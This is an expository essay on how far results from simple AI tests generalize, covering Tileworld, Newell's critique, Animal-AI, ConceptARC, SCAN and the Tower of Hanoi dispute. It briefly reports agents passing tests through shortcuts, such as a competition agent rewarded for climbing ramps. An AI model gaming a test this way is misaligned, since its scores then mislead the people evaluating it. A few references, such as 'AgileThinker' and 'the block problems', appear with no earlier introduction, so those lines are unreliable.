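Hanks argued in some detail against Tileworld experiments, and Cohen later reprinted part of the argument in *Ecological Validity*. Two sets of experiments had tested agents in Tileworld, but Hanks did not think the agents themselves were significant progress. They had at most four basic actions and did not have to reason about the indirect effects of what they did. They were given complete and perfect information about the world without having to gather it, and their goals all had the same form and did not interact strongly. Hanks therefore wanted an argument that the results would inform or constrain the design of a more interesting agent.

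The item about goals shows why such an argument is hard to give. The Tileworld experiments were about how much time an agent should spend thinking. If five holes have no effect on one another, the robot can evaluate each in turn, which takes five calculations. If filling one hole makes another easier or harder to reach, the robot may have to compare all 5! = 120 orders in which it could fill them. With ten holes, the number of calculations is 10 in the first case and the number of orders is 3,628,800 in the second. Removing the simplification about goals therefore changes the amount of computation that thinking requires, which is the quantity under study. A quick filter that saved almost no computation when the holes were independent could be very useful when they are not. The initial finding that filtering brought no clear benefit is thus no more certain to hold in a larger world than a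 positive finding would have been.

Pollack defended the use of simplified worlds, arguing that every experiment simplifies. All three authors welcomed the move towards controlled experiments and urged caution about what people inferred from them. They disagreed mainly about how much confidence a result from a test bed deserves before anyone has tested it elsewhere.

Cohen returned to the question in 1995 with an imaginary conversation between two friends. Fred thinks AI programs are too complicated for simple experiments. Abigail answers that people are complicated too, and psychologists experiment on them all the time. An experimenter does not have to hold every factor constant, because random sampling can turn most of them into noise. Fred also complains that an experiment controlled this tightly can show only small results, and only about the system tested. Cohen agrees with Abigail that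 complexity does not rule out control, but he also takes Fred's second complaint seriously.

Cohen explained the complaint by citing the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had criticized experiments that show a person an image for a fraction of a second. The image is unconnected to anything before or around it, and the person can only start and end each trial. Neisser accepted that these experiments might reveal certain mechanisms, but doubted their relevance to ordinary seeing, in which people move their heads and look again. Cohen saw the same objection in Hanks's list. In both cases the experimenter gains control by removing things that the system would normally depend on.

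Cohen again recommended a shared research question, which makes a result more likely to interest other people but does not show that it holds in a larger world. A more direct test is to remove the simplifications and repeat the experiment. In describing the history of AI, Poole and Mackworth's *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents* treats each simplifying assumption as a dimension with a simple case and progressively more complex ones. An experimenter can therefore move along one dimension at a time.

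Removing Hanks's four simplifications one at a time leaves most combinations untested. If each simplification is either present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds, and this method covers only Tileworld and the four worlds that each lack one simplification. A design could do well in all five and still fail in a world where the agent has incomplete information and its goals also interact, because the agent has to decide which information is worth getting before it knows which goal to pursue first.

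### Whether small results add up

Even when each small result is correct, a collection of them may not add up to an understanding of anything larger. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research who also worked in psychology, raised this worry about experimental psychology in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972). He had to comment on a set of papers at a symposium and thought they were excellent, but he was distressed when he tried to fit them together.

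In Newell's account, psychologists would discover a phenomenon and then run many experiments on it. He listed 59 such phenomena after a few minutes' thought. Psychologists also framed their questions as choices between two options, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. This resembles the game of twenty questions, in which each answer halves the possibilities. Unlike players of the game, psychologists kept reopening old questions, and the issues became less clear with time.

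Newell's main diagnosis was that people can do the same task by different methods, and experimenters often did not know which method they were measuring. Averaging makes this worse. Suppose ten people each learn a word all at once, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on. The average score rises steadily from 10% to 100%, and a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people learn words gradually, though none of these ten did. Newell's rule was never to average over methods. A researcher could make the same mistake with a program that solves short problems by one method and long ones by another.

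Newell proposed three remedies. Researchers could build complete models that carry out the whole experimental task, including the control structure that determines which step comes next. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and design all their small studies to contribute to a single account of it. Or they could keep their many small tasks but require a single program to do them all, starting from the instructions for each.

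The second remedy comes closest to a test of extensibility. Newell's example is a 1969 thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people do multiplications such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau wrote a simulation with half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time needed to move a number into memory. Dansereau measured each quantity in a separate small study, although it would have been easier to choose values that made the simulation match people's total times. The simulation then had to use these measurements to predict performance on the whole task. If the prediction had failed, either one of the small measurements or the account of how they combine would have been wrong.

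Newell was more optimistic about AI, where new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. One of his examples, SHRDLU, was a real advance over earlier language programs, but Winograd later doubted that anyone could extend the microworld approach to common sense. Programs can improve steadily inside one kind of world without yielding principles that work outside it.

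### Measuring transfer

Arguments about whether results in a small world hold in a larger one often stay inconclusive because nobody has run the same comparison in both. Where researchers have, the results are mixed.

Rainbow, a learning algorithm for Atari games, combines an older algorithm, DQN, with six extensions. Its developers tested it on 57 games and removed the extensions one at a time to see what each contributed. In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2021), Johan Obando-Ceron and Pablo Samuel Castro repeated the study on much smaller tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. They estimated that one full evaluation on Atari takes about 34,200 hours on a graphics chip, or five days for each of five runs on each of 57 games. On the small tasks, combining the extensions again gave the best agent overall, and the value of each extension varied from task to task,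 as it had on Atari.

The fairly coarse finding that the extensions are worth combining held at the larger scale, and someone with little money could have learned it from the small tasks. But the value of a single extension varies so much between tasks at either scale that the small tasks are a poor guide to which one will matter in a particular game.

In language modelling, one small test gave the wrong result until researchers changed it. Most language models use attention, which lets the model look back at any earlier word but requires a lot of computation for long texts. Gated convolutions are an alternative that requires less. In a common synthetic test, a model receives a list of pairs, such as a–4, b–7 and c–2, followed by one of the letters, and must give the matching number. Gated convolutions could do this perfectly, so the test suggested that they were as good at recall as attention.

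Simran Arora and colleagues checked this against real text in *Zoology* (2023). They trained 17 language models and found that the best gated-convolution designs were worse than attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Predictions that required recalling something from earlier in the same text accounted for 82% of the gap. On those predictions, an attention model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion, 20 times as many.

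The old test had one query per sequence, but a passage of real text involves many, at unpredictable places and from a large vocabulary. When Arora and colleagues wrote a test with many queries per sequence, the difference between the designs also appeared in the small setting. Gated convolutions needed a wider network as the sequences got longer, while attention did not. The new test also helped them design hybrids that added a limited amount of attention where the input required it and closed 97.4% of the gap on real text.

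Both tests are tiny and artificial, so size and realism do not explain why only the second predicted the results on real text. The first did not require many recalls at once, which is the demand that separates the two designs, so both could get full marks. The range of conditions also matters, since AgileThinker did well in the real-time games only in the experiments with generous time limits. A small experiment predicts better when the experimenter knows what makes the designs differ, keeps that factor in the task and varies it far enough to include the values found in the larger setting.

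To find that factor, researchers usually need some results from the larger setting, as Arora and colleagues did, and these can be hard to interpret. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu argues in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) that noise often dominates comparisons between designs when academic researchers train models on real text, for instance with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu therefore used synthetic tasks that each isolate one ability, such as the number of reasoning steps a model can carry out without writing them out. On these tasks, adding a Canon layer, which takes little compute and mixes each token's representation with those of nearby tokens, roughly doubled the depth of reasoning.

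Allen-Zhu also tested Canon layers on real text at academic scale, and they helped there too. This supports the general finding but cannot confirm every ranking from the synthetic tasks, because noise at that scale can hide or reverse a small difference between two designs. Only larger or repeated training runs could show whether such close rankings hold on real text.

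## What passing a simple test shows

A small task is enough to compare two designs if it shows the difference between them. Judging a single system by its score is harder. Passing a test of general intelligence is evidence of generality only to the extent that narrow systems, which do well on a limited range of tasks, would have failed the test.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let G mean that the system is general and N that it is narrow. Then

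P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) P(G) / [P(pass | G) P(G) + P(pass | N) P(N)].

P(G) is the prior, the probability we gave to the system being general before the test. If 100 of 1,000 systems are general, the prior is 10%. With a 95% pass rate, 95 of the general systems pass. With a 60% pass rate, 540 of the 900 narrow systems pass too. Only 95 of the 635 systems that pass are then general, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 15%. If narrow systems pass only 5% of the time, 45 of them pass, and the probability rises to 95/140, or about 68%.

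Making the test harder does not help if it becomes harder for general and narrow systems alike. If 50% of general systems and 30% of narrow ones pass, a pass still raises the probability that a system is general to only about 16%.

Adding tests helps if narrow systems fail them for different reasons. Suppose a narrow system has an independent 60% chance of passing each of five tests. It will pass all five about 8% of the time, compared with 77% for a general system, so passing all five raises the probability that a system is general to about 53%. But if the same trick works on all five, a narrow system that passes one will pass the rest, so the other four tests add no evidence.

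Nobody knows these pass rates exactly, and researchers have often underestimated how well a narrow system could do.

### Chess and bAbI

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that building a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual endeavour. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is cheap and breeds quickly. At the time, the only good chess players were people, who could also do many other things, so it was natural to assume that a narrow system would play badly.

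IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second on specially built chips, and it could only play chess. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

McPherson (2021) argues in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* that no single task can establish general intelligence, and that researchers may later "downgrade" tasks they once thought required it. Chess is a clear example. The first claim is too strong, because passing one test would be good evidence if narrow systems almost always failed it. But we can't be confident they would fail until people have seriously tried to build a narrow system that passes, as IBM did for chess.

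Weston and colleagues introduced the bAbI tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) as twenty types of toy question, each meant to test one prerequisite for understanding language. In a typical item, the system reads that Mary went to the bathroom and John to the hallway, then must answer where Mary is. Other types require counting, simple deduction or finding a route. A small simulated world generated all the stories. A system passed a type if it answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

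A prerequisite is something a general system must be able to do, so P(pass | G) should be high. That gives no information about P(pass | N). In 2016 Mikael Henaff and colleagues reported a small network that passed all twenty types when trained on 10,000 questions of each. Such a network can exploit the regularity of the stories. To answer the question about Mary, it only needs to find the last sentence that mentions her and return the place in it. This always works in the simplest stories, but it fails on "Mary said she would never go back to the bathroom."

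Small networks have since solved many of the ARC-AGI puzzles as well.

### Shortcuts and control conditions

The rule about Mary is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without the ability the tester had in mind. Psychologists who study animals have dealt with shortcuts for over a century. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans usually failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who did not know the answer or whom the horse could not see. The horse had been reacting to small movements people made when the taps reached the right number.

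Pfungst's trials were control conditions that removed the cue but left the arithmetic unchanged, so a horse that could add would have done just as well. In terms of Bayes' rule, a control condition lowers the pass rate of systems that use the shortcut but not that of systems that have the ability.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to AI and describes three principles of animal experiments. First, the animal must already have the basic functions that the task takes for granted, such as moving and wanting food. Second, success must require the skill under study in addition to those functions. Third, the experimenter must remove or control everything else that could lead to success, such as the smell of food in a maze.

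The Animal-AI arena is a fenced square 40 units wide. The agent is a ball one unit across that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It sees the arena through a camera and earns points for touching green and yellow balls, which stand for food. The experimenter can add walls, ramps, tunnels, pushable boxes and zones that deduct points, and can switch off the lights.

The original test battery has ten categories of 30 tests each. The categories start with finding food in the open, choosing the larger reward, getting round obstacles and avoiding harmful zones, and go on to spatial reasoning and counting. In a test of object permanence, food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to look for it there. In a test of causal reasoning, the agent has to work out which of two blocks it can push without knocking the food into a zone that ends the trial. One category repeats easier tests with different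 colours, which should make no difference to an agent that understands the task. In another, the lights go off partway through, so an agent that only reacts to what it sees will get lost.

Beyret and colleagues kept the tests secret during the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. Entrants knew which objects might appear and could train their agents however they liked, but not on the tests themselves. In a small maze experiment that shows why this matters, one agent trained on mazes with a 2 × 2 layout, and another trained on arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls.

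| Success rate on | Agent trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Agent trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 mazes | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 mazes | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled mazes | 55% | 53% |
| Circular mazes | 41% | 39% |

When tested only on 2 × 2 mazes, the first agent looks like an excellent navigator and the second a mediocre one. The first agent loses most of its lead on a slightly larger maze and nearly all of it on the last two types, because it had mainly learned its training mazes.

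Halfway through the competition, the best entries scored around 40%. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) later compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tests. The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents 34%. Beyret and colleagues had put human performance close to 100%, so it was worth testing actual people. Both groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and at simple choices, and both did badly at using tools. The children were much better at getting round obstacles and at looking for food that had gone out of sight. They had twice as long for each test, to allow for slower reactions, which gave them some advantage.

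The control conditions suggested that the agents were using shortcuts. When the experimenters changed the colours of the walls and floor in a simple food test, the agents' scores changed sharply. The evidence from moving the starting positions is weaker. Scores on one rearranged obstacle test differed significantly from those on the original (p = 0.03), but scores on another did not (p = 0.05). These two results are almost the same, so they give little reason to think that the positions mattered. The competition's winner, an agent called Trrrrr, sought out ramps because its developer had rewarded it for moving upwards. It could therefore pass a test with food at the top of a ramp without working out that the ramp led to the food.

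In a new version of *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) supply two kinds of simple agent that help to estimate how often a narrow system would pass. One acts at random, and the other follows a few hand-written rules, which essentially make it head for visible food and turn when stuck. When the task was to collect ten pieces of food, Dreamer-v3, an advanced learning system with 200 million parameters, easily beat the random agent but did no better than the rule-following one. We can therefore infer very little from success in this task about what Dreamer-v3 has learned. In another task, the agent had to press a button to release food and then collect it. Dreamer-v3 learned to do this and did far better than the rule-following agent, which could not tell which side of the button to press. This result is better evidence of learning, although a programmer could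 easily write rules for the button too.

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested language models in the arena. They completed some of the easiest tests but never did better than the top ten competition agents, and the children clearly beat them wherever the tests were easy enough for the models to score at all. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* found that the leading models of the time scored close to chance on several classic animal tests. These results are now out of date. By 2026 the best language model matched approximate rodent scores on text versions of several laboratory tasks.

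### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Researchers can ask a language model for the rule behind its answer, which they cannot do with an animal. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each.

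The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for a rule along with each grid. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fit the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver must pick the colour in the middle of a row. When the puzzle came as text, with a number for each colour, Claude's rule was to take the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary codes, so the rule would stop working if someone numbered the colours differently, whereas "take the middle one" would still work.

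The table shows how often each model produced the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All the models could run Python code. The rule figures for text are calculated from the shares Beger and colleagues report for right and wrong grids.

| Model | Puzzle format | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
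| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3 | images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got about 21 percentage points more grids right than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, or 9% if we leave out the rules that the researchers could not classify.

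With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For instance, they often got the size of the grid wrong and so failed to apply a rule they had found. Scoring only the right answers would therefore overstate the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understate it with images. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, had already found that a version of GPT-4 that took images did much worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

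The method depends on the stated rules accurately describing how the models solved the puzzles. The grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, which supports this assumption, but a model could still find an answer in one way and describe another. Sorting the rules also takes judgment, and four reviewers who classified the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time. The people and the models also did not work under quite the same conditions, and people who had to work from number codes might take the same shortcuts.

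Using more test grids per puzzle can expose a bad rule without anyone having to read the rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the eight open-weight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of the individual grids. If its mistakes had been random and spread evenly over the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of them (0.63¹⁰). The mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if the model had found the right rule for some and a rule that only sometimes worked for others. The puzzles also differ in difficulty, which would produce some of the same pattern.

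Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with only 18 million parameters on these puzzles and nothing else. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the language models, which were given only three. So a high score on these puzzles is good evidence of a general ability to find rules only if the system has had very few examples to learn from.

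### The review of 445 benchmarks

To rule out shortcuts, a tester first has to decide what the test should measure. Bean and colleagues checked how often designers of language-model benchmarks had done this. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and filtered them by keyword and with a language model's help. Twenty-nine experts then read the rest and answered the same questions about each of the 445 benchmarks that remained.

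Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of these definitions were contested. When people disagree about what "reasoning" means, they will also disagree about whether a method is a shortcut. About 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on test items chosen for convenience. Such items can leave gaps that a score does not reveal. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that passes may still fail with larger numbers. Twenty-one percent required answers in a particular format, which can be difficult for a model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such extra demands separately.

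The reviewers apply their advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that its designers presented as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving the problems takes reading, arithmetic and reasoning, and a wrong answer does not show which of these failed. The reviewers consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find it less clear that a good score shows logical reasoning. Contamination has probably also raised scores over time.

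The percentages in the review are approximate. On the 46 papers that two experts read, they agreed only moderately. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many of the benchmarks that AI companies write for themselves.

### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways to evaluate a system. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well it does the task it was built for. Ability-oriented evaluation describes it by its cognitive abilities, such as memory or spatial reasoning. Results against other players are enough to evaluate a chess program, but task results are not enough for a system meant to handle unforeseen tasks, because past successes do not show what it will do next. *Just aware enough* (2026) adds that isolated successes are a poor guide to how a system will behave when conditions change or something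 goes wrong.

Crediting a system with object permanence, unlike listing the tests it has passed, means predicting that it will also look for food behind a curtain or in a closed box. This prediction can turn out to be false. "Object permanence" can therefore be more than a name for a group of similar tests, even though we can observe the ability only through tasks, and every score for it in Animal-AI is a score for finding balls behind walls.

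If the names of abilities are accurate, tests of the same ability should also agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. The researchers also tried to predict individual answers, first by giving each model one ability level for a pair of benchmarks and then a separate level for each. When a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate levels improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

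In some of the comparisons, the format of a test mattered more than its subject. Benchmarks in which a language model graded free-form answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were meant to measure. When researchers scored BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, by accuracy, it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

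This does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, a reading test and a long jump would produce similar rankings, because older children do better at both. Newer and larger models also tend to do better at most things, and Desai and colleagues note that they did not correct for this. To separate reading from jumping, a researcher would compare children of the same age, or teach some of them to read and see whether they jumped further.

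Abilities that are distinct in people may also be the wrong categories for a machine. Mondorf and colleagues studied how Qwen3.5-27B represents their puzzles internally. They compared a random puzzle's representation with those of two others, only one of which required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. The puzzle with the same operation was closer 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5%. The model's representations thus grouped puzzles more by operation than by the concepts the test's designers chose, although nobody has yet shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

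## What failing a simple test shows

A failed test can look more conclusive than a passed one. A narrow system may pass by a shortcut, but a system that lacks something essential to general intelligence cannot be generally intelligent, whatever else it does well. The usual argument is:

1. The task needs ability A.
2. General intelligence includes A.
3. The system failed the task.
4. The system is therefore not generally intelligent.

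This argument is invalid as it stands. The first premise means that only systems with A can succeed, but the conclusion requires that every system with A would succeed. Someone who set out to drive from Paris to Lyon and never arrived may be a good driver whose car ran out of petrol. To make the argument valid, the first premise has to become "any system with A would succeed at this task under these conditions", which is much harder to defend. By Bayes' rule, failure is strong evidence against generality only if general systems rarely fail the test.

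The other premises can also be false. Most people cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, so general intelligence does not include that ability. A system may also appear to fail because the tester set an impossible problem or marked a correct answer wrong.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what they do under particular conditions). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as they already do to infants and animals.

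Babies may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. But removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

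Firestone describes similar checks for machines. Some image-recognition networks label a pattern of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People find this task trivial, but all nine networks did little or no better than chance. Kim and colleagues blamed the failure on the networks being feedforward, which means that information passes through them once, without loops. Firestone concluded that this difference between people and networks was probably deep. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that a feedforward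 network could learn such tasks. The original failure was therefore good evidence about nine networks with a particular training, but much weaker evidence about what feedforward networks can do.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how much the form of a test matters. Auxiliary demands are what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds an auxiliary demand, because the solver also has to understand the stories. Using larger numbers doesn't add one, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

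In one experiment, Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked each model which sentence was more correct, and they also compared the probabilities the model assigned to each. The second method does not require the model to understand a question. In another experiment, models solved digit puzzles either by writing the answer or by assigning the right option a higher probability than the others.

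Across 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as the models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four kinds of task. The exception was a set of trick questions such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (The answer is $1.50.) When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten stages of its training, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier.

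Suppose two models would each solve 90% of a set of problems if they understood the instructions. The larger one understands the instructions 95% of the time and the smaller one 40%. Leaving aside lucky guesses, they will score about 86% and 36%, and the gap will look like a difference in problem-solving ability.

The right test depends on the claim, so the less demanding test is not always the right one. Understanding the question is an auxiliary demand if the claim is about grammar. But a model that cannot use its knowledge of grammar to answer a simple question about grammar is missing something relevant to general intelligence.

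### Recombining simple commands

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used an artificial language called SCAN to test whether neural networks could do the same. Its 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice" and "walk left and run", each translate into a sequence of actions.

Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on combined commands for the other verbs. These networks got only about 1% of the new combinations with "jump" right. Lake and Baroni also trained networks on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required more. At best, these networks got about a fifth right.

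Training choices explained much of the failure, which had seemed to show that such networks cannot recombine what they have learned. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Róbert Csordás and colleagues changed some basic settings of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it for longer and encoded the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. Accuracy on COGS, a similar test with English sentences, rose from 35% to 81%. The different versions scored almost the same on ordinary test items, so researchers who used those items to choose their settings could not notice the problem.

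On SCAN's long commands, the best version reached 100% when training included commands of up to 26 actions. With the original limit of 22, it still got most of them wrong. The settings therefore explained only part of this failure.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks in which words kept changing meaning. The network had to work out each new meaning from a few examples and then combine it with others. It made errors on fewer than 1% of SCAN's new word combinations, including those with "jump", while the same type of network without this training made at least seven times as many. So the architecture did not cause the earlier failure with "jump". But the network with this training got every long command wrong.

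A language model had already solved nearly all of SCAN's long commands. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave them to an OpenAI model called code-davinci-002, along with a few worked examples. With examples that showed step-by-step reasoning, it got 16% right. With 14 examples that first split the command into shorter ones, it got more than 99%. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower score clearly underestimated what it could do. A critic could reply that splitting a command into parts is exactly the ability SCAN was meant to test, and that the examples supplied it.

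### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

In one kind of analogy puzzle, people see "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did about as well as university students, or better, on such letter strings and on most other analogies they tried, including the digit puzzles that Hu and Frank later used.

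GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text containing the alphabet, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with letters in a different order. Suppose an alphabet begins h, k, a, r, t, m. If "h k a r" changes to "h k a t", then "k a r t" should change to "k a r m". People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, while GPT-3 and two later models, including GPT-4, did considerably worse with the new ones. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to reason by analogy was less general than the first results had suggested.

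Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new test also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run programs to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people.

Counting matters more for some problems than for others. In the example above, the solver only has to find t in the list and read the next letter. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter, so difficulty with counting is a weak explanation for failures there. But if "h k a" changes to "h k t", the last letter moves two places. The solver then has to notice the distance, find r and move two places to m, which gives "k a m". A wrong answer here doesn't show whether the solver miscounted or missed the analogy.

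The experiment with programs does not fully separate difficulty with counting from difficulty with the rest of the task, because a program can do more than count. A cleaner control would print each letter's position beside it and leave the rest to the model. If counting was the only obstacle, the scores should recover.

Unfamiliar symbols affect some newer models much more than others. When the block problems used random names, GPT-5's score fell by almost half while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only a little, so not all language models share GPT-4's difficulty.

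### The Illusion of Thinking

A similar dispute reached the newspapers in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step, and gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

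The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver must first move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. This takes M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1 moves, which gives M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1.

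Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly with 5 disks. The reasoning models began to fail with 7 or 8 disks and almost never succeeded with more. Near this point they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they were far from their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

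In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test measured how much a model could write. A move takes about 10 tokens, and the models could produce at most 64,000. The table shows what this limit implies. It also gives the chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake for two hypothetical solvers, one that gets 99% of moves right and one that gets 99.9% right.

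| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | No mistake at 99% per move | No mistake at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The output limit makes puzzles with 13 or more disks impossible to complete, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those with more than 12. The limit cannot explain failures at 8 disks, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were stopping before they reached the limit, quoting one output that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came well before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and stopping early would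 not cause wrong moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Their answers were very accurate, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could reproduce the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could have devised it or could carry out its steps themselves.

The last two columns of the table suggest a simpler explanation. A solver with a constant 1% error rate per move would usually succeed with 5 disks and almost never with 10, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The sharp collapse therefore doesn't require any change in how the solver works. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would delay the collapse by only about three disks.

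*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. Models had to give the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, which made memorized solutions useless. Accuracy fell as c grew, as it would if small random errors accumulated. This explanation also fits the finding that supplying the method did not help, since knowing the method does not prevent slips in carrying it out.

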